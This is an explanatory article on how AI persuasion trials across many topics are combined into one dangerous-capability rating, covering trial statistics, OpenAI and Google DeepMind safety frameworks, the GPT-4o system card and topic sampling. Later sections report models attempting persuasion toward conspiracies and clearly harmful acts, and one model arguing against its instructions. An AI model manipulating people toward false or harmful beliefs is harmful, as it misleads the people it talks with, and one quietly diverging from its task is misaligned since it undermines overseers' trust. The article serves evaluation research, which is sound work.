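# Combining persuasion trials on many topics into one dangerous-capability rating

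## How AI persuasion is tested and rated

A persuasion trial is a randomized experiment that measures how far a message or a conversation shifts people's opinions. Political scientists have long run such trials on campaign advertisements and leaflets. AI developers now run them on chatbots, because an unusually persuasive chatbot that can talk with millions of people at almost no cost could help someone swing an election or run a scam. Developers usually test several topics and get a separate result for each, but their safety rules require a single rating of whether the model is dangerously persuasive. Combining the results into one rating takes a series of choices, and two analysts with the same data can reach opposite ratings by choosing differently.

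### One trial, step by step

Suppose the topic is whether cities should charge cars to enter the centre. (The numbers in this example are invented.) Researchers recruit 400 people, typically through an online panel, and ask each person how strongly they support the charge on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers then randomly split them into two groups of 200. One group chats with an AI instructed to argue for the charge, and the other reads a human-written essay that argues for it. Afterwards everyone answers the same question again.

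Persuasion trials measure an AI against a comparator, which may be an essay, no message, static information cards, a campaign advertisement or a human expert. The choice matters a great deal because a chatbot that is much more persuasive than no message may be little more persuasive than a good writer.

Say the AI group moves 9 points toward the charge on average and the essay group moves 5. The topic estimate is the difference, 4 points. If the essay had moved people further than the AI, the estimate would be negative.

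Google DeepMind's (2026) manipulation trials follow the same outline. Researchers record each participant's initial attitude, randomly assign participants to a non-AI baseline or one of two AI conditions, and then record the attitude again. They also include a task that elicits behaviour, because people can report a new opinion without acting on it, and they finish with a survey and a debriefing.

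Random assignment is what lets researchers credit the 4 points to the AI. Without it, the people who chose to chat might have been easier to persuade in the first place. With it, the groups differ only by luck of the draw, and statisticians know how large that luck tends to be. They express it as the standard error, the typical size of the chance error in an estimate. It depends on how much individuals vary and on how many of them took part. If people's shifts have a standard deviation of 20 points, and each group has 200 members, then

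standard error = √(20²/200 + 20²/200) = √4 = 2 points.

Researchers ask the question twice because people's opinions on a road charge differ far more than their shifts do. If the final answers have a standard deviation of 30, comparing only those answers between groups of 200 people gives a standard error of 3. Reducing that to 2, the standard error from comparing shifts, would take 450 people per group. With either method, halving the standard error takes four times as many participants.

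The 4 points are an estimate of the true effect, which is the difference researchers would find if they could run the same trial on an unlimited number of similar people. A 95% confidence interval gives a range of plausible values for the true effect. It extends about two standard errors (more precisely, 1.96) on either side of the estimate, in this case from 0.1 to 7.9 points. If researchers repeated the whole trial many times and computed an interval each time, about 95% of those intervals would contain the true effect.

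Analysts use a one-sided test to check only whether the AI is more persuasive than the comparator. The analyst assumes the true effect is zero and calculates how often chance alone would produce an estimate of 4 points or higher. With a standard error of 2 points, such an estimate is at least two standard errors above zero, which would happen about 2.3% of the time. By convention, analysts call a result statistically significant when this probability is below 5%, so any estimate above 3.3 points passes.

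Passing the test shows only that the effect is probably above zero, not that it is large enough to be dangerous. Suppose a developer sets its danger threshold, the effect size that calls for a higher risk rating or more safeguards, at 5 points. The interval from 0.1 to 7.9 includes values on both sides of the threshold, so the trial doesn't establish whether the model is above or below it. An estimate that fails the test is also ambiguous, because the AI may have no advantage or the trial may have been too small to detect one.

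### Why a framework needs one rating

The large AI developers publish safety frameworks that set out which dangerous abilities they test for and what they will do if they find one. These frameworks centre on capability thresholds, levels of ability at which the company's obligations change. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) calls its main thresholds Critical Capability Levels, the levels at which a model without safeguards "may pose heightened risk of severe harm".

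A threshold needs a yes-or-no reading because most of the decisions that depend on it are yes-or-no. Under its framework, Google treats a model that reaches no threshold as an acceptable risk for release. If a model reaches the manipulation level, staff must build and test safeguards, write a safety case (a structured argument that those safeguards have reduced the risk to an acceptable level) and get it through an internal review before outside release. Google also recommends stronger protection against theft of the model's weights, the files that hold what it has learned. In another risk area, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* in September 2026 that its model Astra had met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, and that one rating triggered a requirement for stronger safeguards. Twelve separate persuasion results cannot trigger such a requirement until someone turns them into a rating.

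Google also sets alert thresholds slightly below its critical levels, because models improve quickly and one that passes today's assessment might cross the critical level before the next. When a model crosses an alert threshold, analysts study it more closely. If they conclude that it is still far from the critical level, Google may move the alert threshold.

### OpenAI's persuasion scale

OpenAI was early to rate persuasion on a formal scale. Its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, dated 18 December 2023, tracked persuasion alongside cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and model autonomy, with four levels of risk for each.

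| Level | What the model can do | OpenAI's reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Low | Match the effect of "reading a low-quality article" | Such articles are common and have little impact |
| Medium | Match "typical human-written content", such as an op-ed in a reputable outlet or a talk with a randomly chosen person | Cheap labour for biased journalism, campaigns and scams |
| High | Match "a country-wide change agent" | Could dramatically affect elections |
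| Critical | "Convince almost anyone to take action on a belief" against their natural interest | Could serve to control states or extract secrets |

Every level below critical compares the model with something people already read or hear. The reasoning was that strong persuasion is rare because it takes human effort, and that a model could produce anything up to its own level of persuasiveness with almost no such effort. The rating mattered because OpenAI allowed itself to release only models that scored medium or below once safeguards were in place.

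OpenAI rated its model GPT-4o medium on this scale in 2024. It did not say how many points of attitude change separate medium from high, and it described its thresholds as speculative. Nor did it say how to rate a model that beats an op-ed on some topics and loses to it on others, although it did set a rule for its four risk categories, under which a rise in any one was enough to trigger its commitments. OpenAI also required tests on the "worst known case", meaning the most dangerous version of the model, such as one that engineers had fine-tuned for the misuse in question. It left open whether the most dangerous topic should count in the same way.

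The persuasion category lasted sixteen months. In April 2025 OpenAI replaced the beta with its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which tracks only risks that are plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and instantaneous or irremediable. A risk counts as severe only if it could kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cause economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI wrote that persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion". It did not discuss each criterion separately, though the passage relies on the definition of severe harm. It added that many of the problems need society-wide solutions. In the accompanying announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI said it would handle persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. The new framework also dropped the low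 and medium levels for every category.

Reactions to OpenAI's change were split. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, quoted an outside AI safety researcher who found it reasonable, partly because manipulation is hard to evaluate before release. Oren Etzioni, who founded an organization that fights AI-manipulated content, called it a mistake given how persuasive the models were becoming. Courtney Radsch of the Brookings Institution objected that persuasion may be gravely dangerous to particular people, such as children, even if it is not to everyone. Her objection applies beyond OpenAI, because an average over many people or topics can hide such concentrated harm. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology disliked the timing and worried that companies might drop a risk just as their models approached it. Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating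 AI risks* lends that worry some support, reporting that recent OpenAI models had already reached medium on persuasion. The old rules would have barred the release of a model rated one level higher until safeguards lowered its score.

OpenAI's severity argument is coherent. A shift of a few points on an attitude scale doesn't kill anyone, and the damage from a manipulated election would be slow and hard to trace. But the argument only addresses which harms belong in the framework, not how to measure persuasion. Another company took up the measurement problem five months later.

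### Google DeepMind's manipulation threshold

Google DeepMind published the third version of its Frontier Safety Framework on 22 September 2025. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025), which announced it, introduced a Critical Capability Level for harmful manipulation. The current edition, version 3.1 of 17 April 2026, keeps almost the same wording. A model reaches the level if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts" as people interact with it, so that additional harm on a severe scale can reasonably be expected. Google labels the level exploratory and warns that it may change substantially. Version 3.1 also added a lower tier of "tracked" levels for significant but less than severe harm, none of which yet covers manipulation.

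This definition is hard to apply to a table of topic estimates because "systematically" is ambiguous. It could mean that the model out-persuades the comparator on average across topics, that it does so on nearly every topic, or that it reliably persuades one person after another on a single topic, which is all a propagandist with one cause needs. A set of results can easily satisfy one of these readings and fail the other two.

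"Substantially" has no numerical definition. A 3-point advantage over a skilled writer might be trivial in a landslide but decisive in a close vote, so the right figure probably depends on the context. The phrase "identified high stakes contexts" requires the analyst to name the contexts, but it doesn't specify how many, or whether crossing the line in one is enough. Google said in its safety report on Gemini 3 Pro that it had concentrated on the high-risk domains its internal experts judged "least remote". That is a sensible way to allocate testing resources, but it gives those experts considerable influence over the rating.

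In a footnote to its definition, Google specifies that "additional" harm means harm relative to a world without generative AI. A trial can therefore use silence, static cards or a human writer as its baseline, but not an older chatbot. The definition also requires changes in both belief and behaviour, so an attitude scale alone covers at most half of it. The link from attitude scores to harm on a severe scale has to come from outside the trial, and Google acknowledges in general terms that its assessments will often involve some subjective analysis.

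### The frameworks at the end of 2026

Neither company has since filled these gaps in its framework. In late September 2026, version 3.1 was still the newest edition on DeepMind's list, according to *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI* (Rijo, 2026). Google still uses the threshold. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), from October, has a section on harmful manipulation with a separate assessment against the critical level.

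OpenAI has brought persuasion back in a weaker form. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026), which it wrote to meet California's frontier AI law and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, lists harmful manipulation as one of four risk areas. The other three have graded tiers, but manipulation has none. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and says that monitoring after release may deal with the risk better than testing before release. In August, after a security incident and early signs of Astra's hacking ability, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would revise the Preparedness Framework again, but it did not mention persuasion. The categories in its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (17 November 2026) are still biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement.

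Of these two developers, only Google DeepMind currently holds its models to a persuasion threshold before release, and its definition of that threshold includes no formula for combining trial results into one rating, so the analyst has to choose one.

### Twelve results in search of a rating

An invented example makes the difficulty concrete. A developer runs the trial described above on twelve political topics, with a human writer as the comparator each time. The topic estimates, AI minus human writer and sorted from highest to lowest, are

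6, 5, 4, 2, 2, 1, 1, 0, −1, −2, −3 and −3 points,

each with a standard error of 2.

The plain average is 1 point in the AI's favour, which seems too small to threaten democracy. But the three largest estimates each pass a one-sided test on their own, and if the topic at 6 points is an upcoming referendum, that result may matter more than the average. However, the human writer was more persuasive on four topics, and twelve noisy trials can be expected to produce a few results that favour the AI by chance.

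The safety team has to report one of three results to the people who decide on release: the model is below the danger threshold, the model is above it, or the question is not settled.

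## GPT-4o's medium rating from three results out of twelve

OpenAI faced a version of this problem with GPT-4o, a model that handles text, images and speech. It released the model on 13 May 2024 and published the safety results on 8 August in the *GPT-4o System Card*, a public account of the model's tests and risks. The persuasion results were mixed, and OpenAI turned them into a rating of medium without publishing the rule it used.

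### The text result

OpenAI compared GPT-4o's articles and chatbot conversations on a few political topics with articles by professional human writers. GPT-4o's text was not more persuasive overall, but OpenAI reported that it "exceeded the human interventions in three instances out of twelve". OpenAI concluded that the text "marginally" crossed from low into medium risk.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel that reviews test results and advises the company's leaders, recommended rating GPT-4o borderline medium for persuasion and low for cybersecurity, biological threats and model autonomy. A model's overall rating was its highest category rating, so GPT-4o was rated medium risk overall.

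The rating had little practical effect, since OpenAI's rules allowed it to release models rated either low or medium, but it did shape how the public saw the model. Samadi (2026), in *When an Evaluation Becomes a Claim*, an essay on AI safety reporting, points out that a label like "medium" is repeated more easily than a qualifier like "marginally". Any single rating has this problem, and it gets worse when readers can't trace the label back to the results.

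### The voice study

OpenAI tested speech with a different design. Participants either listened to an audio clip or held a conversation, in each case with GPT-4o or a human as the speaker. OpenAI then measured the shift in their hypothetical party preferences, and again a week later. More than 3,800 people took part, all in US states where three election forecasters considered the Senate race safe. OpenAI did not explain that restriction, but it presumably wanted to avoid influencing a close election. At the end, it played participants clips arguing the other side.

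The chart in OpenAI's web edition of the card gives the effects in percentages:

| Format | GPT-4o, immediately | Human, immediately | GPT-4o's effect as a share of the human's | GPT-4o, one week later | Human, one week later |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Audio clip | 6.08 | 7.82 | 78% | −0.72 | 1.19 |
| Conversation | 5.74 | 8.85 | 65% | 0.82 | 1.78 |

With the human speaker as the comparator, the AI's estimate is about −1.7 for clips and −3.1 for conversations. OpenAI rated the voice low.

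Most of the immediate effect disappeared within a week, whether the speaker was an AI or a human. About 14% of the effect remained for the AI conversations and about 20% for the human ones. OpenAI's text gives no standard errors for these figures, so a reader can't tell whether the −0.72 reflects a real backlash against the AI clips or chance.

The text study measured opinions on particular topics, while the voice study measured party preference, which may be harder or easier to move. The studies also used different human comparators. The two ratings therefore don't show that GPT-4o persuades better in writing than in speech.

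### What OpenAI left out

OpenAI said that it based both ratings on preregistered thresholds, meaning that it set them before seeing the results. Preregistration stops a company from changing the thresholds afterwards to get the rating it wants. But OpenAI did not state the thresholds in the card, so outsiders can't check them. It also gave no sample size for the text study, so readers can't work out how large the chance errors were.

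Nor did OpenAI explain what an "instance" was. Twelve instances could be twelve topics, but the labels on the chart in the web edition suggest otherwise. They name only three topics: abortion, the minimum wage and immigration. Each topic has liberal and conservative results, with three bars apiece. The three bars are probably the human article, the AI article and the AI chatbot, since those are the formats OpenAI described. That would make

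3 topics × 2 political sides × 2 AI formats = 12 comparisons with a human article.

This reconstruction is an inference, though the numbers fit it well. It doesn't show whether "liberal" and "conservative" refer to the message or to the people who received it.

If the reconstruction is right, the twelve results cover only three topics, and half of them compare a chatbot with a static article. The topics are all long-running disputes in American politics, so the results are weak evidence of how GPT-4o would do on other topics. If all three AI wins came from the chatbot, its advantage might come from holding a conversation rather than from writing better arguments.

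The twelve comparisons would also overlap, because each human article would be compared with both the AI article and the chatbot. If readers of one human article happened to shift their opinions very little, both AI formats would look good against it. So the twelve results would contain less independent evidence than twelve separate trials.

### Two meanings of "exceeded"

Most importantly, OpenAI doesn't define "exceeded". The word may mean that the AI's advantage was statistically significant in three comparisons, or only that the AI's estimate was higher than the human's in three. These findings are very different, and the difference can be calculated.

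Suppose that the AI and the human writers are in truth equally persuasive in all twelve comparisons, and treat the comparisons as independent for now. If each one has a probability p of counting as a win for the AI by chance, the probability of exactly k wins is

P(k wins) = C(12, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)¹²⁻ᵏ,

where C(12, k) is the number of ways to choose k comparisons out of twelve. This is the binomial distribution, the same formula that gives the chance of k heads in twelve tosses of a coin.

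Take significance first. Many analysts use a two-sided 5% test, which looks for a difference in either direction and so gives the AI a 2.5% chance of a false win in each comparison. With p = 0.025, the formula gives

- no wins: 73.8%
- one win: 22.7%
- two wins: 3.2%

These add up to 99.7%, so the chance of three or more false wins is about 0.3%. With a one-sided 5% test, it rises to about 2%. With either test, three significant wins would be good evidence that GPT-4o beat professional writers in at least one case, even though it didn't beat them overall.

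If "exceeded" only meant a higher estimate, three out of twelve would be weak evidence that GPT-4o was less persuasive than the human writers. If they were equally persuasive, each comparison would be a coin toss, and the AI would be expected to come out ahead in about six of the twelve. It would come out ahead in three or fewer about 7% of the time (1 + 12 + 66 + 220 = 299 of the 2¹² = 4,096 equally likely patterns of wins and losses).

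The overlap between comparisons changes these figures somewhat. If each human article were used in two comparisons and all the groups were the same size, the chance errors of those two comparisons would have a correlation of 0.5. The last column of the table accounts for this correlation.

| What "exceeded" means | AI wins expected by chance | Result in question | Probability if all twelve are independent | Probability if pairs share a human article |
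| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Significant, one-sided 2.5% test | 0.3 | three or more | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| Significant, one-sided 5% test | 0.6 | three or more | 2% | 3% |
| Higher estimate | 6 | three or fewer | 7% | 11% |

Sharing makes very high and very low numbers of wins more likely, because wins and losses tend to come in pairs. This weakens the evidence in every row, but three significant wins would still be hard to explain by luck.

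The published text doesn't make clear whether OpenAI was counting higher estimates or significant differences. Both readings fit the overall result that the AI was no more persuasive in aggregate, since it could have done slightly worse in the other nine comparisons whether its three wins were clear or narrow. Reporting how often the human articles "exceeded" the AI might have settled the question. A count of nine would almost certainly mean OpenAI was counting higher estimates, while one or two, with the rest too close to call, would mean it was counting significant differences.

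In the invented set of twelve results, the AI has the higher estimate on seven topics, but only the top three estimates are significant. A developer could truthfully report seven wins or three, depending on the counting rule.

Readers at the time interpreted the card differently. The Verge, in a story excerpted by the site beSpacific as *OpenAI says its latest GPT-4o model is ‘medium’ risk*, reported that some of the model's writing could sway readers more than human text, though not overall. Zvi Mowshowitz (2024), in the newsletter *AI #77: A Few Upgrades*, understood OpenAI to have found both text and voice less effective than human persuasion. For text, that goes beyond what OpenAI wrote, since "not more persuasive" also covers a tie. But his reading would be natural if the AI had the higher estimate in only three comparisons.

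### Which rule produced the rating?

The GPT-4o system card can be read as basing the persuasion rating on the model's most persuasive results, although OpenAI never said that it did this. GPT-4o had no advantage over human writers on average, but it had one in three of the twelve results, and the rating went up to medium. OpenAI also used the highest rating when it combined its four risk categories, so letting the worst few topics decide the persuasion rating would have been consistent with that.

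A simpler explanation is that OpenAI's 2023 definition let a model reach medium by matching typical human writing, without beating it anywhere. If GPT-4o's text came close to the professional articles on average, it could qualify for medium regardless of the individual results in the twelve comparisons. This would also explain why OpenAI rated the voice low, since its effects were only 65% and 78% of the human level.

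A later OpenAI rating supports the same reading. The *OpenAI o1 System Card* (December 2024) also rates o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, as medium because its arguments were "similarly persuasive to human-written text on the same topics". It adds that o1 did not outperform top human writers or reach the high threshold. The rule here is whether the model matches human writers, with no count of wins. However, OpenAI wrote this four months later about a different model and different tests, so it's only indirect evidence about the GPT-4o decision.

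A mock scorecard in OpenAI's 2023 framework suggests instead that a tie would not be enough for a medium rating. Its example of a medium-risk model wrote political articles that raised belief "significantly compared to human-generated controls". By that standard, OpenAI would have needed the three wins to justify medium. The company stressed that the scorecard's details were purely illustrative, so it is weaker evidence than the definition itself.

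Matching humans is probably the better explanation, since it accounts for both the text and the voice ratings using OpenAI's own definition. But it depends on a number that OpenAI did not give in the text of the card. "Not more persuasive in aggregate" could describe an AI with 99% of the human effect or 50%, and only the first is comparable in any ordinary sense. The word "marginally" suggests that GPT-4o was near some threshold, but that threshold could have been for the average effect, the number of wins or something else.

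The choice of human comparison also matters. In the o1 card, OpenAI reported a test that compared replies from several models, including GPT-4o, with randomly selected human replies. Each model's reply had a roughly 80–90% chance of being judged more persuasive than the human one. The test didn't measure whether anyone changed their opinion, so this figure can't be compared directly with the August results. But the human standard was also very different, and OpenAI's definition of medium allowed either standard. GPT-4o was a borderline case when compared with professional writers, but would have looked comfortably medium if compared with a random person's reply.

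## Defining the question and choosing the topics

OpenAI's three wins out of twelve are hard to interpret partly because the company didn't say whether the twelve results represent political disputes in general or only the few topics in the study. An analyst who decides this before the trial can choose topics that fit the question and will know which number to compare with the danger threshold.

### Five quantities a rating could describe

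In the formulas below, θⱼ (the Greek letter theta) is the true effect on topic j, J is the number of topics, and T is the danger threshold. A topic includes the side the AI argues for, because a model may argue better for a road charge than against one. A rating could describe any of the five quantities below. The last column applies each formula to the invented set of twelve, treating the estimates as true effects and setting T at 5 points.

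| Quantity | Formula | Invented set |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mean over a stated population of topics | (θ₁ + θ₂ + … + θ_J) / J | 1 point |
| Harm-weighted mean, where topic j has weight wⱼ | (w₁θ₁ + … + w_Jθ_J) / (w₁ + … + w_J) | 2.25 points, if the referendum topic has weight 5 and the others 1 |
| Share of topics above the threshold | (number of topics with θⱼ > T) / J | 1 in 12, or 8% |
| Upper percentile, such as the 90th | Smallest value that at least 90% of the θⱼ do not exceed | 5 points |
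| Effect on one named topic r | θᵣ | 6 points for the referendum |

So the same twelve results can give 1 point or 6, on either side of the threshold.

How meaningful the mean is depends on the population of topics it represents, such as every policy question that national pollsters asked last year or every proposition on next year's ballots. If a developer names no population, it can lower the mean by adding topics on which hardly anyone changes their mind. Harm weights might reflect how many people a decision affects or how close the vote is likely to be. These weights are judgements, so the developer should set them before seeing any results.

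The share of topics above the threshold does not depend on how far above it they are, so a topic at 5.1 points counts the same as one at 20. The 90th percentile does not reflect the size of the effects in the top tenth, which includes the referendum in the invented set. The effect on a named topic avoids both problems but does not show how large the effect would be on other topics. The estimate is also likely to be too high if the analyst picks the topic after seeing the results, because the largest of twelve noisy estimates is usually partly due to luck.

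Very different patterns of effects can also have the same mean. In a conference talk, *Topic Sampling*, Rainey, Clifford and Leeper (2023) compared four artificial populations of topics that all had an average effect of 0.36. In one, every topic had the same effect. In another, the effects took only two values, and the between-topic spread was 0.72, twice the average. *Estimators for Topic-Sampling Designs* (Clifford and Rainey, 2023) suggests reporting the standard deviation across topics and the effects on particular topics, as well as the typical effect. A developer can report all of these, but it still has to say in advance which quantity decides the rating, and the right one depends on how the harm would come about.

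### Treating a few topics as if they were all topics

Psychologists studying language faced the problem of generalizing from a few examples. Suppose a researcher tests whether people read concrete words faster than abstract ones by showing twenty of each to a hundred volunteers. A significance test that allows only for differences among volunteers treats the forty words as if they were the whole language. The result might disappear with forty other words, however many volunteers took part. The psychologist Herbert Clark criticized this practice in 1973 as the "language-as-fixed-effect fallacy".

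In *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, Forster and Dickinson simulated experiments and found that, in extreme cases, the standard tests produced false alarms at least ten times as often as they should. Raaijmakers and colleagues (1999) wrote in *How to deal with "The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy"* that Clark's critique had profoundly affected the analysis of memory and language experiments, but they thought misconceptions about it were common.

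Communication researchers had the same problem with messages. If an experiment compares one emotional leaflet with one factual leaflet, any difference in their effects could come from the emotion or from something peculiar to those two leaflets. Jackson and Jacobs (1983) proposed a different design in *Generalizing about Messages*. Researchers should use several messages for each treatment and treat the choice of message as a source of random variation, as Brashers and Jackson (1999) later summarized the proposal in *Changing Conceptions of "Message Effects"*.

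One alternative to testing multiple messages in one study was to keep running single-message studies and combine them afterwards by meta-analysis. *The Search for Reliable Generalizations About Messages* defended the multiple-message design as more dependable, efficient and practical. Decades later, *The generalizability crisis* objected that few psychologists treat stimuli or tasks as random factors, even when they clearly intend to generalize beyond them.

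In the invented set, the conclusion depends on whether the developer cares only about its twelve topics or about a larger population they stand for. If it cares only about the twelve, the standard error of their 1-point average is 2/√12 = 0.58. The average is 1.7 standard errors above zero and passes a one-sided test. If the twelve stand for a larger population, the developer may also have drawn, by chance, topics that suit the AI. The between-topic spread in the invented set, τ, is about 2.2 points after the analyst removes chance error. Including this spread raises the standard error to 0.86, so the average is only 1.2 standard errors above zero and fails the test.

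Adding participants without adding topics makes this problem worse. Suppose the AI has no advantage on average across the population of topics. An analyst who uses the smaller standard error will find a significant advantage 13% of the time, rather than the intended 5%. With ten times as many participants on twelve topics, the false-alarm rate rises to 32%, because the standard error shrinks while the chance variation from the choice of topics stays the same.

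Rainey, Clifford and Leeper propose topic sampling as a remedy. The researcher lists the population of topics, draws a random sample from it, runs the same experiment on each sampled topic and fits a single model to all the results. They recommend about 25 to 50 topics.

Recent AI studies vary a lot in how they choose topics. The first study in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) used two issues, with chatbots arguing for immigration and against the minimum wage. That may be enough to compare models, since all four argued the same two cases, but it provides little evidence about political issues in general. If τ, the standard deviation of effects across topics, were 2.2 points, sampling only two topics would by itself contribute a standard error of about 1.6 points.

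In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), chatbots tried to get people to sign real UK petitions. The statistical model had a random intercept for each issue, which allows some petitions to attract more signatures than others but doesn't allow the AI's effect to differ between petitions. The variation in the AI's effect is what matters for generalizing. The researchers also reran the analysis leaving out each issue in turn. This is a useful check on whether one petition accounts for the result, but it doesn't widen the confidence interval to cover untested petitions.

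### The 707-issue study

The largest AI persuasion study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), covered 707 political issues. It recruited 76,977 UK adults for three experiments with 19 AI models. Each person was randomly assigned one issue and rated their agreement with statements about it twice, on a 0–100 scale. Between the two ratings, the treatment group talked to a model, while the control group had no persuasive conversation. The persuasive conversations averaged seven turns and nine minutes.

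The first ten issues came from polls by the company YouGov. The researchers chose issues that covered different policy areas, balanced liberal and conservative positions, and already had moderate public support. If nearly everyone already agrees with a statement, there is little room to move them further. But selecting for moderate support also means the ten issues aren't typical of all the issues people hold opinions on.

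For the other 697, the researchers collected 611 topics from YouGov's website and had GPT-4o filter out those that were irrelevant to British politics, too specific to Britain or about individual people, which left 384. They also named 15 broad policy areas, and GPT-4o generated six sub-topics for each area and four positions for each sub-topic, or 360 positions. Finally, they reviewed the combined list of 744 by hand and removed unclear or awkward items.

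This list has far better coverage than those in most persuasion studies, and anyone can see how it was compiled. But it isn't a random sample from a population defined independently of the study, so an average over it describes the issues selected using YouGov, GPT-4o and the researchers' own judgment.

The average conversation moved opinions by 9.4 percentage points relative to the control group. The combinations of model, prompt and training that a statistical model predicted to be most persuasive moved them by 15.9 points. Among people who initially disagreed with the position, the two effects were 15.2 and 26.5 points. A month later, 36–42% of GPT-4o's effect remained, a larger share than OpenAI found after a week in its voice study of party preference.

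None of these figures can go straight into a rating that compares AI with a human writer, because Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI with no persuasion at all. Besides the topics, a developer has to specify the exact model version, the prompt and the people in the sample, since leaving any of these open means it can change its rating without changing its topics. In Hackenburg and colleagues' results, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved people by 11.8 points, while the August 2024 version moved them by 8.6. Telling models to argue with facts and evidence produced an effect of 10.6 points, against 8.3 for a basic instruction to be persuasive.

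The study covered so many issues that it can't identify a dangerous one with any confidence. The second and third experiments had 47,417 participants for 697 issues, or about 68 people per issue. Even if half of those 68 had been in the control group and the rest had all talked to the same model, the standard error for one issue would have been about 6 points (assuming that outcomes have a standard deviation of 25).

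### Dividing participants among topics

A developer with a fixed budget faces the same choice between many topics and precise results on each. Suppose N participants are divided equally among k topics, half of each topic's participants talk to the AI and half see the comparator, and the outcome has a standard deviation of σ. Each group then has N/(2k) people. The variance of a topic estimate, which is the square of its standard error, is

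σ²/(N/2k) + σ²/(N/2k) = 4σ²k/N.

Averaging k such estimates divides this variance by k, which leaves 4σ²/N. The luck of the topic draw adds τ²/k, so

variance of the mean = τ²/k + 4σ²/N.

The second term doesn't depend on the number of topics, so adding topics always makes the estimate of the mean more precise, but it also increases 4σ²k/N. The results below assume 7,500 participants, σ = 25 and τ = 2.2.

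| Topics | Participants per topic | Standard error of the mean | Standard error of each topic estimate | Chance that the sample includes no dangerous topic, if 10% are dangerous |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 12 | 625 | 0.86 | 2.0 | 28% |
| 50 | 150 | 0.66 | 4.1 | 0.5% |
| 150 | 50 | 0.60 | 7.1 | almost zero |

Increasing the number of topics from 12 to 50 makes the mean noticeably more precise, but going on to 150 does little, because the mean's standard error can't fall below 0.58 without more participants. This fits the advice to sample 25 to 50 topics.

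The last column is the chance that a random topic is safe, raised to the power of the number of topics. For twelve topics, with 10% of topics dangerous, that is 0.9¹² = 0.28. A developer that wants a 95% chance of including at least one dangerous topic needs 29 topics if 10% are dangerous, and 299 if only 1% are.

A trial can include a dangerous topic and still fail to detect the danger. Suppose the AI has a true advantage of 5 points on one topic. That topic has about an 80% chance of passing a one-sided test against zero if the trial covers 12 topics, but only about a one-third chance if it covers 50.

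Developers can partly avoid the trade-off if they know in advance which topic worries them most. They could assign 2,500 of the 7,500 participants to the referendum and the other 5,000 to 50 randomly chosen topics. The standard error would be 1.0 points for the referendum and 0.77 for the mean of the random topics, both lower than with twelve equal trials. The estimates for the 50 individual topics would be very rough, with a standard error of 5 points each. This design suits a rating based on the mean or on a named topic, but not one that depends on finding an unexpected danger. The analyst also has to exclude the referendum from the random sample's average, or give it only the weight it would have in the population, because it wasn't chosen at random.

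### Topics that models refuse

Random sampling assumes that every topic in the population can be used in the trial, but some of the most harmful ones can't, because it would be unethical to have an AI try to talk people into terrorism. The model may also refuse to argue for them. *It's the Thought that Counts* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2025) avoided the ethical problem by measuring only whether models attempt persuasion, not whether they succeed. Its Attempt to Persuade Eval has 600 topics, with 100 in each of six categories: harmless facts, harmless opinions, controversial issues, conspiracy theories, undermining human control of AI, and acts that nearly everyone considers harmful, such as mass murder.

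Each conversation is between two AIs. One tries to persuade the other, which plays a person who starts out sceptical. A third AI judges whether each message is an attempt at persuasion, and in a check it agreed with human labels 84% of the time. Every model attempted persuasion on all the harmless topics. On the clearly harmful ones, GPT-4o attempted it in 59 of 100 cases, although it refused every direct request for help with the same acts.

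By February 2026, the large developers' models differed in how often they would attempt persuasion on clearly harmful topics. Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, found that OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 almost never did, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro did about 90% of the time with its reasoning setting on low and about 25% with it on high. Even a refusal rate should therefore be reported with the test settings. All three models have since been superseded, but the set of topics a model will argue can still change with each release. If analysts average only over the topics that each model accepts, a new model may look more or less persuasive than the last one because it argued about different topics.

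An attempt rate also can't stand in for an effect. A model may argue for something monstrous every time and convince nobody.

### Refusals in trials with people

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing harmful persuasion with real participants. In four experiments, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and discussed it with a model instructed to argue for or against it. People who had heard the case for a conspiracy then had a second conversation that corrected the false claims. In the first experiment, they ended up believing the theory about 6 points less than when they started. The experiments had no control group, so the effects are changes from before to after the conversation, but earlier studies with the same method had found almost no change in people who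 talked about something unrelated.

Standard GPT-4o rarely refused, and it raised belief in the conspiracies by 11.9 points on a 0–100 scale. A version trained not to refuse raised it by 13.6 points, but the difference between the two wasn't statistically significant. In the fourth experiment, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised belief by 23.2, 16.1 and 20.9 points. GPT-5.2, given the same instructions, lowered it by 14.0 points. It argued for the conspiracy in 21.4% of conversations, argued against it in 62.5% and declined in 15.6%.

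A model that refuses to argue as instructed can still change people's views, as GPT-5.2 illustrates. In an invented example, a model argues as instructed in 20% of conversations and moves people by +10 points, declines in another 20% and moves nobody, and argues the opposite case in the remaining 60% and moves people by −15 points. The analyst could handle these conversations in several ways.

| Treatment of refusals | Estimated effect | What it measures |
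| --- | --- | --- |
| Drop every conversation in which the model didn't comply | +10 | Persuasion in the conversations where the model happened to comply |
| Score them as zero | 0.2 × 10 = +2 | Persuasion if every refusal left opinions unchanged |
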